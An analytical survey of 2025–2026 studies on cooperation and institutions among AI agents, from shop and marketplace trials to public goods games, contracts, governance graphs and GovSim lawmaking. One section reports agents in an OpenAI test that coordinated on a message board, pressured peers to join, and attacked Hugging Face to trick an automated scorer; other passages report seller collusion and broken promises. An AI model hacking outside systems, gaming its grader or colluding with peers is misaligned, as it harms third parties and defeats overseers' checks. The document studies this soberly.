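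The shop became more profitable. Anthropic attributes much of this to a rule requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and some to firmer prompts. It also acknowledges that customers had grown tired of asking for deals. All of these changed at around the same time as the model, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Claudius remained easy to fool. When an employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the company had voted on a name for the chief executive, Claudius accepted the claim. GPT-OSS similarly accepted that scissors beat rock.

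In the laboratory games, Claude models were among the best at withdrawing from partners who exploited them. Several differences may explain why Claudius did worse in the shop. The games report every defection plainly after each round, whereas each customer in the shop made a small, friendly request, and nothing marked even the hundredth as exploitation. The games also pit the model against another player, while a customer asking for a favour closely resembles the users it was trained to help. Claudius's role may also have mattered, at least in the first phase, when the prompt cast it as the owner. Several models in Cook and colleagues' study were more generous as players than as advisers.

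### Buyers that take the first offer

Even a buyer who isn't generous can lose money by failing to shop around. Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Magentic Marketplace*, using a simulated market where agents worked for both customers and businesses. The market had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent was told to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. It searched for businesses, questioned their agents, received proposals and paid.

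The customer's benefit from a purchase was

value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. The value was twice the average price of the items. At an average price of 10 dollars, a correct purchase gains the customer 10 dollars and a wrong one loses 10.

When the program gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary keyword search, as the list of results grew from 3 businesses to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. These percentages exaggerate how often the agents chose wrongly, because a wrong purchase both forfeits a gain and adds a loss. If every purchase had been correct at first, 22 wrong ones in 100 would be enough to cause a 44% fall.

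Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. Competition keeps prices down only if buyers are willing to go elsewhere, so a business selling to these buyers would gain more by responding faster than by lowering its prices.

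The instructions were to get the lowest price, so they cannot explain this behaviour. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the models' limits interact with the market's design, with more conversations filling up an agent's context window and making a poor early proposal more likely. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it can do. The study compared the agents with simple rules, such as always choosing the cheapest matching menu, rather than with human shoppers, who might also tire of a list of 100 restaurants.

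The result resembles GPT-5 mini's willingness to accept almost any share in the ultimatum game, but GPT-5 mini had no better offer available, while the market agents often had one and didn't look for it. An operator could correct this fairly easily, for instance by requiring agents to collect three proposals before paying anyone.

### Agents that helped one another against the rules

In July 2026, agents cooperated on a much larger scale, and in a way that harmed others. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and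 Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents on the board impossible tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. After one agent confirmed that the attack could succeed, participation quickly rose from about 20% of the agents active on the board to over 90% of the 533 active during that period.

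Wijk and colleagues report that the agents that joined the attack recognised it as unethical and outside their task, but believed it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Agents seem to have rarely objected to the attack itself. At least one decided not to take part after concluding that another agent was acting maliciously.

Some agents also made sacrifices, running experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing so that others would learn from the result. A few tried to recruit agents that had little of their allowance left, sometimes pressing them hard. One recruiter told its target that it had no score left to lose, that its help would save hundreds of others, and "please honor commit". An agent in that position had little to lose by agreeing. Others took a real risk for information that would reach the board only after they had stopped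 running, so they could not benefit from it.

Agents on the board developed rules within days. An agent could claim ownership of a piece of shared work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, an owner had gone silent and its work had disappeared. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the work. It looked up what an earlier agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the work when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules did not always hold. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and then went ahead, and some agents ignored requests to hold off.

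A disposition to help peers is only one explanation for this behavior. A general trick for fooling the scorer would have benefited nearly everyone on the board, so sharing information also helped each agent with its own task. Agents built on the same model also tend to reach the same conclusion from the same messages, so 700 participating agents are weaker evidence than 700 people deciding separately. Imitation probably contributed, since participation rose sharply after the first success, and coordinating agents assigned many of the jobs. The participants were also not typical, since they were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched and many had found the board while already looking for a way to cheat. The agents' stated reasons may also omit their actual motives. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report,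 though they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

The laboratory games had shown parts of this behaviour. Copies of one model often cooperate with each other, and GPT-4o's groups cooperated while hardly punishing anyone. Because GPT-5.2 tended to defect in the last round, one would have expected agents to help less near the end of their run, but those agents ran on other models and often had little left to gain by holding back. The games leave out people outside the group. A contribution in a public goods game helps every player and harms nobody else, so a high score does not show whether an agent would also help its peers deceive the firm that runs it. Human reciprocity can also serve a group at the expense of outsiders, as in Fehr and Gächter's example of workers who punish colleagues for exceeding the group's production quota.

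## Which institutions raise cooperation among agents in experiments?

The agents on OpenAI's message board made rules about ownership and vetoes, but there was no comparable group without rules. Several experiments in 2026 provide that comparison by adding an institution to a game and recording what changes.

Institutions differ in what they require of their members. An automatic fine works on anyone who dislikes losing money and can anticipate it. Voluntary punishment also requires members who will pay to punish others. Promises require members who keep their word, and a reputation system requires members who read the records and act on them. If agents lack the human dispositions behind punishment, promises and reputation, institutions that rely only on self-interest and foresight should work better for them than the others.

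### Four mechanisms for selfish players

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four institutions in a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a traveller's dilemma and a trust game. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels. In one-shot games without any of the institutions, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time, whether or not it reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games.

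Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they see what happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, players change partners every round and see each new partner's recent record. A longer version of the record also covers the people that partner played with, which helps distinguish justified defections from selfish ones. Under mediation, a player can let a mediator choose her move, following a published plan that depends on which other players have also used the mediator. Under a contract, players agree to pay one another according to the actions they take. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves, voted on them, and played under the winning proposal.

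In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. If a contract makes a lone defector transfer t points to the cooperator, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − t, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns t and defecting earns 1. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does if t is above 1. A mediator can achieve nearly the same by cooperating for both players if both hand over their moves, and defecting for a player who hands over alone. Handing over then never earns less than defecting, and it earns 2 instead of 1 if the other player also hands over.

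In the table, 0 is what a player earns when everyone defects and 100 is what it earns when everyone cooperates. Each model played with all the others.

| | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Reputation, longer record | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 62 | 38 | 27 | 86 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 9 | 63 | 28 | 15 | 87 | 106 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 13 | 65 | 20 | 9 | 85 | 114 |
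| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 59 | 33 | 28 | 76 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | 50 | 34 | 26 | 24 | 45 |
| Qwen3 30B | 9 | 54 | 40 | 32 | 58 | 78 |
| Average | 7 | 59 | 32 | 23 | 70 | 80 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish players if future interaction is likely enough and, for reputation, the record is full enough, but the proof does not rule out universal defection. A good contract makes cooperation worthwhile whatever the others do, while a good reputation helps only if later partners reward it, which these agents mostly did not do. Under reputation, they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Reputation still recovered about two-thirds of the possible gain in the trust game, but almost none in the traveller's dilemma.

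The longer record lowered cooperation even more. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, by contrast, Claude societies became more generous when donors could see a longer record.

Mediation and contracts failed mainly when a model used them badly. GPT-4o often chose its own move when delegating to the mediator was better, and sometimes worked out the best action but then picked at random to "stay unpredictable". Claude's low score under contracts comes from the public goods game, where it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected. It averaged about 85 in the other three games. Its public goods result varied widely over only three repetitions, so a few bad contracts may explain it. Scores can exceed 100 because contracts transfer points between players.

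Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population whose users gradually switch to whichever models earn most. With no mechanism, the average fell from 7 to 2. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 99, as models that handled the mechanism badly lost users. Because these mechanisms had already made cooperation profitable, copying success favoured cooperators, whereas it destroyed cooperation in Willis and colleagues' large groups.

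### Talk, peers and a manager

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) added institutions to a public goods game one at a time in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*. Five agents each received 20 tokens a round for 20 rounds, and every token put in the pool returned 0.32 tokens to each agent. The prompt again told agents to maximise their own earnings. Any contribution above zero counted as cooperation, so the table also gives average contributions. The team twice ran the condition with no messages and no manager.

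| | Cooperation, no messages (first / second run) | Cooperation, with messages | Contribution, no messages (second run) | Contribution, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% / 100% | 100% | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% / 99.5% | 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% / 55.5% | 93% | 5.6 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% / 97% | 100% | 9.7 | 15.1 |
| Grok 3 | 16% / 4.5% | 95% | 0.4 | 19.0 |
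| Qwen Plus | 0% / 0% | 62% | 0.0 | 5.7 |

Gemini's rate fell by 40 points between two runs of the same condition and DeepSeek's rose by 33, so only large effects are informative here. Letting agents send messages had a large effect. Average contributions rose from 5.9 tokens to 14.7 with both public and private messages, to 14.5 with public messages only, and to 9.5 with private messages only. The messages were not binding, so selfish players should ignore them in a one-shot game. Over 20 rounds, however, a public plan can help even selfish players settle on a contribution level and notice who falls short.

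Qwen broke 13.3% of its promises across all the experiments, roughly ten times the rate of any other model, and 33.5% when messages were public and there was no manager. It still contributed more with messages than without, so communication can raise cooperation even in a group of agents that don't reliably keep their promises.

The next institution was a manager, who saw every contribution and could spend 10 tokens a round on punishments and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent took 3 tokens from an agent or gave it 3. Groups with a manager could also talk. Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok's cooperation rose from 16% to 95% with talk alone, and to 100% with talk and a manager who could punish. Qwen cooperated 62% of the time with talk alone and 56 to 76% with a manager as well. The manager therefore added little to the effect of talk in groups where every agent ran on the same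 model.

Managers mattered more in groups that mixed models. When five of the six models played together with messages but no manager, cooperation was between 80.5% and 99.5%, and an elected manager raised it to 99 or 100%. Four Claude agents could keep a single Qwen agent contributing without a manager. When a group without a manager contained both Grok and Qwen, those two agents' contributions fell towards zero by the last round. These comparisons rest on few games, with only two trials for each group without a manager.

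Paying the manager 5 tokens a round increased private deal-making. Qwen's offers rose from 12 to 26 per 100 agent-rounds, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok went from none to a few. GPT-4o still made none. Seyedin and colleagues compare this to corruption, but they also count harmless offers, such as one agent proposing that both contribute 10 tokens. Agents honoured only 18% of the deals the team could trace.

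Reducing oversight had a smaller effect. When a punished agent could not see who had punished it, the rate of broken promises rose from zero to 2.0% for Claude, 2.4% for GPT-4o and 4.3% for Grok, while Qwen's stayed near 21%. Elections changed almost nothing. Groups built on one model never replaced a manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. However, most groups were already cooperating, so voters had little reason to replace their managers.

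### Voluntary sanctions and automatic ones

An agent acting as manager may still decline to punish. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* compares punishment by volunteers with punishment by a program. Its 18 traders, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and gained only from consuming the other two. An agent offered a trade could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Agents were told in the prompt that they had no obligation to cooperate. They could talk in all eight markets, and seven of the markets each had one additional mechanism.

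After round 50, the program began adding traders that always cheated, and by the end there were 16 of them. The table gives the ordinary agents' average utility, summed over rounds.

| Added to talk | What happens about cheating | First 50 rounds | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Completes a trade if both sides delegate it | 359 | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents drop cheats and link to others | 339 | 1,352 |
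| Automatic penalties | A program warns, fines, then suspends | 318 | 1,288 |
| Nothing | Agents can warn one another | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A party that breaks a signed deal pays 6 | 271 | 1,130 |
| Reputation scores | Agents can avoid low scorers | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | The victim pays 1 to file a case | 206 | 852 |
| Voluntary sanctions | Any agent pays 1 to remove 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

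Voluntary sanctions came last, 43% below talk alone. The study attributes this to agents leaving the punishing to others, but that can't fully explain the result, because a market where nobody punished would have done about as well as talk alone. Excessive punishment is a more likely cause, as it was in Bin Tareaf's public goods groups. The study does not report how often agents used sanctions, and it ran each market only once.

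The penalty program checked each agent's last five rounds. Cheating on more than 40% of trades, for example, led to a warning, then to fines of 2, 4 and 6, and then to three rounds of suspension. Before the scripted cheats joined, the market with penalties did no better than the market with talk alone. Fines could not deter scripted agents, so the later advantage probably came from suspending them.

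Contracts also did worse than talk alone, although they had done best in *CoopEval*. Agents rejected 723 of 4,817 proposed contracts, let another 725 lapse, and broke 21% of those that fell due. Breaking a contract carried a flat penalty of 6, and each unit of a good was worth 3 to whoever consumed it, so an agent could still gain by breaking a contract for more than two units. Every trade also needed its own proposal, review and signature, whereas agents in *CoopEval* agreed on one contract and then played one game under it.

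The market study adapted its automatic penalties from the "governance graph" that Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose in *Institutional AI*. The graph is a public map of the states an agent can be in, such as active, warned, fined and suspended. It specifies which actions an agent may take in each state and which observable events move it to another, including the good conduct that restores it to active. Pierucci and colleagues argue that human institutions draw on moral commitment, emotion and concern for reputation as well as formal consequences, and that AI systems may have no reliable equivalent of these motives. Their graph therefore relies only on formal consequences. It resembles Ostrom's graduated penalties, except that in her account the small first penalty worked largely through shame.

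They also argue that this approach scales better than checking the agents, because 100 agents form 4,950 pairs that might misbehave together, but a designer needs to verify the graph only once. The claim about verifying only once seems too optimistic, because verification includes confirming that penalties exceed the gains from breaking the rules, and those gains can change as agents join.

In a companion paper, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether a governance graph reduces collusion between sellers. Two agents repeatedly chose how much of several goods to supply, and could raise their profits by dividing the market, each specialising in different goods. The team compared no regulation, a written ban in the prompt, and a graph with automatic penalties, running each condition 90 times across six pairings of models. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without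 regulation and 5.6% of runs with the graph. The written ban produced no reliable improvement.

The institution here is meant to stop agents from cooperating with each other at their customers' expense. The study compares fairly directly a rule that depends on agents' respect for rules with one that carries a penalty. But the regulator and the study's collusion score both rely on public market outcomes, so sellers may have learned to avoid the pattern being monitored without competing much harder.

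### Agents that write their own laws

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the type of institution. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents make their own. The setting is GovSim, a simulated fishing commons that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. In Rehm's version, five agents fish a lake for up to 12 rounds, and the fish they leave double before the next round, up to the lake's capacity:

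next stock = min(capacity, 2 × (stock − total catch)).

A full lake with a capacity of 100 can therefore supply 50 fish every round. Each agent needs 7, so the group needs 35. An agent that catches too little draws on its savings and drops out for good when they no longer cover the shortfall.

After fishing, agents could propose laws, written as short computer programs, to cap catches, impose penalties, move savings or expel a member. Software tested each law and showed voters its immediate effects. If a majority approved, the law ran automatically in every later round, so agents didn't have to trust each other to obey it.

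Rehm ran eight models five times each. With a capacity of 100, the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving rose from 52.5% without lawmaking to 75% with it. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the difference is not statistically significant after correction for Rehm's six comparisons. When capacity fell to 65 during the game, 5% of groups succeeded with or without laws. When it fell to 56, one in 40 groups succeeded with laws and none without.

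A lake of 56 fish supplies 28 a round, exactly enough for four agents, so expelling one member early would have saved the rest. Across all three lakes, 17% of proposed laws had a preview that named someone to be expelled, but only 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits.

Selfishness explains only part of this. A selfish agent should oppose its own expulsion but support someone else's. In the scarcest lake, agents voted for 6% of the laws that would have expelled them and only 18% of those that would have spared them. Most of these laws were also harsher than necessary, since 91 of the 118 would have expelled at least two members.

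However, many voters were willing to harm a peer when the harm was delayed and the preview showed no victim. Rehm tested one expulsion law, varying only when it would take effect. It won 8% of votes when the preview named an immediate victim and 55% when the expulsion would come later and the preview showed no victim. Many voters understood the delayed version, since two-thirds of those who saw its usual summary mentioned the expulsion in their reasons.

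More resources helped groups succeed, usually without expulsions. The shortage was 7 fish a round, or at most 84 over the game, so a treasury of 100 could cover it. With that treasury, 11 of 40 groups succeeded, ten of them with all five members. Letting the models reason at length also produced 11 successes, but all 11 groups had expelled members.

### Does relying on self-interest work better?

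Within each study, the institutions that worked better were mostly those that need only self-interest and foresight. In *CoopEval*, contracts and mediation led to more cooperation than reputation did. In the marketplace, the three mechanisms that improved on talk either let agents protect themselves at no cost or left enforcement to a program, while the two worst required agents to pay to act against a cheat. Penalties reduced collusion, but a written ban did not.

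There are three counterexamples. Marketplace contracts needed only self-interest, but they did worse than talk because they were cumbersome and had a weak penalty. Unenforced messages, which seem to depend on members keeping their word, more than doubled contributions in Seyedin and colleagues' groups. In the scarcest lake in Rehm's experiment, purely selfish voters should have passed a law expelling one member, and the agents' reluctance to pass it contributed to the group's collapse.

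The experiments also put institutions that depend on goodwill at a disadvantage, because the prompts in *CoopEval* and the marketplace and hierarchy studies all told agents to pursue their own earnings. The ranking is therefore most useful for agents whose operators give them similar instructions, as many firms will.

Cooperation may depend less on agents' foresight than on how easily they can see which action gives them the highest payoff. Repetition doesn't require goodwill either, but each player has to predict how others will respond to her. In *CoopEval*'s public goods game, where each player had two others to predict, repetition recovered only a third of the possible gain, compared with 88% for contracts. When Tewolde and colleagues tested different settings, reputation worked slightly better when another round was less likely, the opposite of what we would expect from selfish players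 with foresight.

The most successful mechanisms also had free and accurate enforcement. A program observed every move in *CoopEval* and every delivery in the marketplace, and collected payments without error. An employer who wants to reward a nurse for noticing that a patient looks worse has no such program, so these results apply best where a computer can verify what each side did.

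## Should rules assume selfish agents or rely on their goodwill?

When no program can verify what each side did, a designer has to either assume every agent is selfish or rely on goodwill. Assuming selfishness means giving up on anything the rules can't enforce, but some agents may not have the goodwill to rely on.

### Designing for knaves

In a 1741 essay, David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man a knave who cares only for his private interest. He thought this was false as a description of people, but observed that they behave worse for a party than for themselves, because their own side approves of whatever serves it. That reason applies fairly well to agents, since several models in Cook and colleagues' study gave away much less as advisers than when playing for themselves.

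Mechanism design, a branch of economics that Leonid Hurwicz began around 1960, gives the maxim a mathematical form. The designer assumes that all participants will do whatever benefits them most, and looks for rules that make those choices produce a good result. In one kind of sealed auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at 60, and whose strongest rival bids 50, pays 50 whether she bids 55 or 60. If she bids below 50, she loses the auction and misses a gain of 10. She can't do better than bid her true value, so the seller doesn't have to rely on her honesty.

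Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, applies this idea inside a single AI system. Chai compares training on human ratings to a city without property or traffic law, where police have to correct every act. Chai instead proposes dividing the system into modules that compete for computing resources, under rules that make good behaviour the most advantageous option for each. In Chai's view, property rights work the same way, making theft less rewarding than trade without making anyone less greedy. To the objection that a module might still gain more by cheating, Chai replies that norms and conventions also count among the disadvantages of cheating. This reply mostly renames the problem, because someone still has to make those disadvantages large enough to deter cheating.

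Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, reaches a similar position on open networks, where agents with many owners meet without a central controller. Ruan takes a list of necessary institutions from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who gave shared values the highest place in a social order. But competition may favour deceptive agents, so Ruan wants enforcement to depend on incentives and cryptography rather than agents' willingness to follow norms.

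### Goodwill that incentives displace

The economist Samuel Bowles argues in *The Moral Economy* (2016) that rules designed for selfish people can make people selfish. People draw conclusions from an incentive about whoever set it, and may decide that they should look after themselves. In December 2001, Boston's fire commissioner replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. About ten times as many firefighters called in sick that Christmas and New Year as the year before. As with the day-care fine, the rule seems to have weakened a sense of obligation, and firefighters began to treat sick days as an entitlement.

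Another objection is that no set of rules covers everything, as with the nurse's employment contract. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the theory of incomplete contracts from the 1980s. Trivedi and colleagues add that incentives lose their effect as participants adapt to them, until the institution either changes or stops working.

### Situations a contract cannot tell apart

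Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, use the theory of incomplete contracts to argue that good rules also need good agents. Their agent maximises

V = u + λW,

where u is its own payoff, W is everyone's total payoff, including its own, and λ is the weight it gives to that total. A selfish agent has a λ of zero. Because W includes u, the agent values another player's point at λ/(1 + λ) of its own. With a λ of 1, for example, the other's point is worth half as much.

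A contract can set different rules for two situations only if the parties can verify which one occurred. A hospital may be able to verify that a nurse interrupted her round, but not whether a patient looked worse. She should stop and call a doctor if a patient looked worse, and carry on otherwise, but the contract must pay her the same for stopping in either case. Huang and colleagues call a group of situations incontractible if the contract can't distinguish between them and no single course of action is best in all of them.

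They then define a set of rules' cooperation gap as the average difference between the highest possible total payoff and the highest total that selfish agents can reach in a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only her own move. The theorem is that this gap is above zero for every set of rules the contract's language permits, provided that in some situations with a real chance of occurring, none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium. The gap is at least p × γ, where p is the probability of the least likely situation and γ is the smallest loss in total payoff from any outcome short of the best. In social dilemmas, agents with a high enough λ can eliminate the gap because the best outcome becomes an equilibrium for them.

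### Two firms and hidden effort

In the main example, two firms' agents build software together. Each agent can contribute with high effort, contribute with low effort, or defect by contributing nothing and still using the result. A contract can forbid defection, but nobody can verify effort. The illustrative payoffs below follow the formula from Huang and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments, with the first firm's payoff listed first.

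| | Second firm: high effort | Low effort | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm: high effort | 12 / 12 | 9 / 14 | −6 / 18 |
| Low effort | 14 / 9 | 8 / 8 | −10 / 18 |
| Defects | 18 / −6 | 18 / −10 | 0 / 0 |

Without a contract, each firm does best by defecting whatever the other does, and both end up with nothing. A contract can forbid defection, but a firm whose partner works hard then earns 14 by slacking and only 12 by working hard. Fines can't remove this incentive to slack, because the verifiable record is the same whether the firm slacks or works hard.

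The contract creates a milder problem than another prisoner's dilemma, to which Huang and colleagues compare it, because a firm whose partner slacks earns 9 from high effort and 8 from low effort. In equilibrium, one firm therefore works hard and the other slacks, for a total of 23 out of a possible 24. If the firms can't agree on which will slack and each chooses at random, the equilibrium total averages 20.

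To reach 24, a firm with a hard-working partner has to give up 2 of its own points to raise the total by 1. It will do so if λ is at least 2, which means it values the partner's points at least two-thirds as much as its own. A λ of 0.5 is enough to stop it defecting on such a partner, so the contract only replaces the weaker goodwill needed to prevent defection. Reaching 24 still depends on the firm having the stronger goodwill.

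### How much the theorem assumes

The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumption that none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium, since selfish agents in equilibrium must then fall short of the best. An incontractible group of situations does not guarantee this shortfall on its own, because selfish players who can see which situation they are in may have their own reasons to act well.

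Huang and colleagues defend the assumption as realistic. They concede that it fails when a contract can cover everything or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome, but they consider such cases rare. They also derive it for social dilemmas in which an agent can defect without changing the evidence, or in which the largest possible penalty is smaller than the gain from defecting. An agent that gains 150 by cheating and can lose at most 100 will cheat even if it is certain to be caught. Contracts may also have gaps because clauses are expensive to write or enforce, some situations are too complex to describe, or the parties prefer to stay vague.

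Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised the best-known objection to such arguments in 1999. They argued that parties who can forecast their possible payoffs and commit never to renegotiate can often write a contract in terms of those payoffs, without describing the situations that produce them. Huang and colleagues reply that other economists have challenged these conditions as too demanding for people with limited foresight. Language-model agents might meet at least the commitment condition more easily, since their operators could put a contract into software that nobody can change.

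The theorem therefore shows that rules fall short where its conditions hold, but not how often they hold. The preprint abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* refers to a loss that no "realistic" mechanism can eliminate. The conference abstract replaces "realistic" with "common", which is a more modest claim.

### Agreements that leave out effort

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. Two copies of a model played one-shot games based on AI safety stories, such as two companies deciding how strictly to police misuse of their models. The prompt listed the payoffs. In some conditions, the players first negotiated an agreement, which could not mention effort. In conditions with enforcement, another model turned the agreement into code that could fine players, move points between them or override their visible actions.

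The table gives the share of games with hidden effort that reached the best joint outcome, averaged over the five models. In the stag hunt, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains nothing by defecting against a partner who cooperates.

| Best joint outcome (%) | Told to maximise own payoff | No such instruction | Told to maximise the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, no agreement | 0 | 9 | 100 |
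| Unenforced agreement | 10 | 89 | 100 |
| Enforced contract | 39 | 87 | 100 |
| Stag hunt, no agreement | 15 | 28 | 100 |
| Unenforced agreement | 17 | 94 | 100 |
| Enforced contract | 32 | 82 | 98 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an unenforced agreement raised the share of games in which uninstructed models reached the best outcome from 9% to 89%. The agreement didn't mention effort, so these models did more than they had promised, as a hospital hopes its nurses will. But the example prompt in Huang and colleagues' paper includes the instruction "Honor your commitment", so the models may have been obeying an instruction as much as keeping their word. Instructing the models to be selfish removed most of the effect, leaving the share at 10%. That remainder came entirely from GPT-5.4 mini, which reached the best outcome in 52% of games, while the other four models never did.

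Under enforced contracts, the gap between the selfish and prosocial columns is about 60 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma. In games without hidden effort, it was only 16 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This supports the idea that contracts fail when they can't cover behavior such as hidden effort. However, the percentages exaggerate the harm because they count an outcome worth 23 of 24 payoff points as a failure. Selfishly instructed models with enforced contracts earned 63% as much as prosocial models without contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87% as much in the stag hunt.

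The last column is weaker evidence for prosocial agents than it looks, because Huang and colleagues instructed these agents to maximise the group's total and gave them the numbers they needed to do it. The models followed the instruction, but this doesn't test whether training could produce goodwill that persists when an operator tells the agent to be selfish.

Without such an instruction, most of the models showed little concern for the other player's payoff. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from games with no hidden effort and no agreement, by finding the λ and random error that together made the models' choices most likely. λ was at or near zero for four of the five models. GPT-4o, the oldest, had a λ of at least about 4, so it valued the other player's points at roughly 80% of its own or more.

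These estimates are hard to reconcile with the effect of unenforced agreements. An unenforced agreement changes no payoffs, so an agent that puts no weight on total welfare (λ = 0) should ignore it. Gemma's estimated λ was zero, yet it reached the best outcome in every prisoner's dilemma after making such an agreement. λ evidently doesn't capture whatever made Gemma cooperate.

The table also contains a hint of the displacement Bowles describes. Enforcement helped the models instructed to be selfish, but models without that instruction did worse with an enforced contract than with an unenforced agreement in nine of ten comparisons (five models in two games). The margins of error are wide, and the two conditions differed in more than enforcement. In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues gave Grok a fixed contract and varied only whether the prompt described it as enforced. Grok broke the contract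 in 4% of choices when it was described as enforced and 27% when it was not. But that test covered only visible breaches, and lost goodwill would appear in effort that a contract's enforcer can't observe.

### Badly drafted laws and a single selfish member

Huang and colleagues also tested contracts in GovSim, the simulated fishery, with five agents fishing for up to 12 months. Groups of prosocial agents caught about 120 tons more in total than groups of selfish ones, while unenforced agreements added about 30 tons. When the stock doubled every month, a group could sustainably catch at most 600 tons.

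When the fish multiplied at a known rate, enforced contracts reduced the catch by about 28 tons, even though it was easy to write an ideal contract limiting each agent to 10 tons a month. Agents often set the limits far too low. One group of GPT-4o agents allowed each member 1.5 tons a month until the stock recovered to 75 tons. When a contract was demonstrably wasteful, agents renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds. These contracts failed because the agents drafted them poorly, so the result is little evidence for or against the theorem. It better supports having people or tested software write the rules.

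Relying on goodwill also has a weakness, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, because a single selfish agent can make the fishery collapse and earn more than the others in the process. They suggest that agents inspect one another's code for a prosocial instruction before dealing with each other. The inspection would have to cover the exact version of the agent that carries out each transaction, because operators can easily change the prompt.

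### Agents that recognise norms

Concern for total welfare is also a crude form of goodwill. An agent that cares only about the total will take 10 points from one person to give 11 to another, and will break a promise whenever doing so raises the total. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing games in which the division with the highest total is also fair.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue for agents that are competent with norms. They worry, for example, about trading software that obeys the letter of financial regulations while violating their spirit. A utility function records that someone prefers honesty to a small gain, but not that she values honesty because it makes trust possible. Without that reason, an agent has little basis for deciding what to do in a new kind of case. Written principles can include reasons, but they object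 that plain text lacks the structure a model would need to reason from those principles reliably.

This ability matters when contracts are incomplete. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that human contracts work despite their gaps because courts and shared norms supply the missing terms, and that AI systems would need something similar. An agent that knows what people in a trade regard as proper effort can fill a gap without calculating everyone's payoffs. Trivedi and colleagues discuss digital institutions that would classify agents' conduct quickly enough for the agents to share a standard for what counts as a breach.

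But an agent can recognise a norm and still break it, as Claude Mythos 5 sometimes did. Edelman and colleagues also describe their approach as mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

### Participants that can be copied

Both the knave and the good citizen are modelled on people, each of whom has one body, one bank account and one reputation. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) argues that human institutions are therefore a small sample of the possible ones. Economists have studied many markets and firms, but all of these were designed for participants with the same basic capacities. Language-model agents have different capacities. For example, a firm can copy an agent's skill without copying its debts, whereas a person needs years of training to learn someone else's skill.

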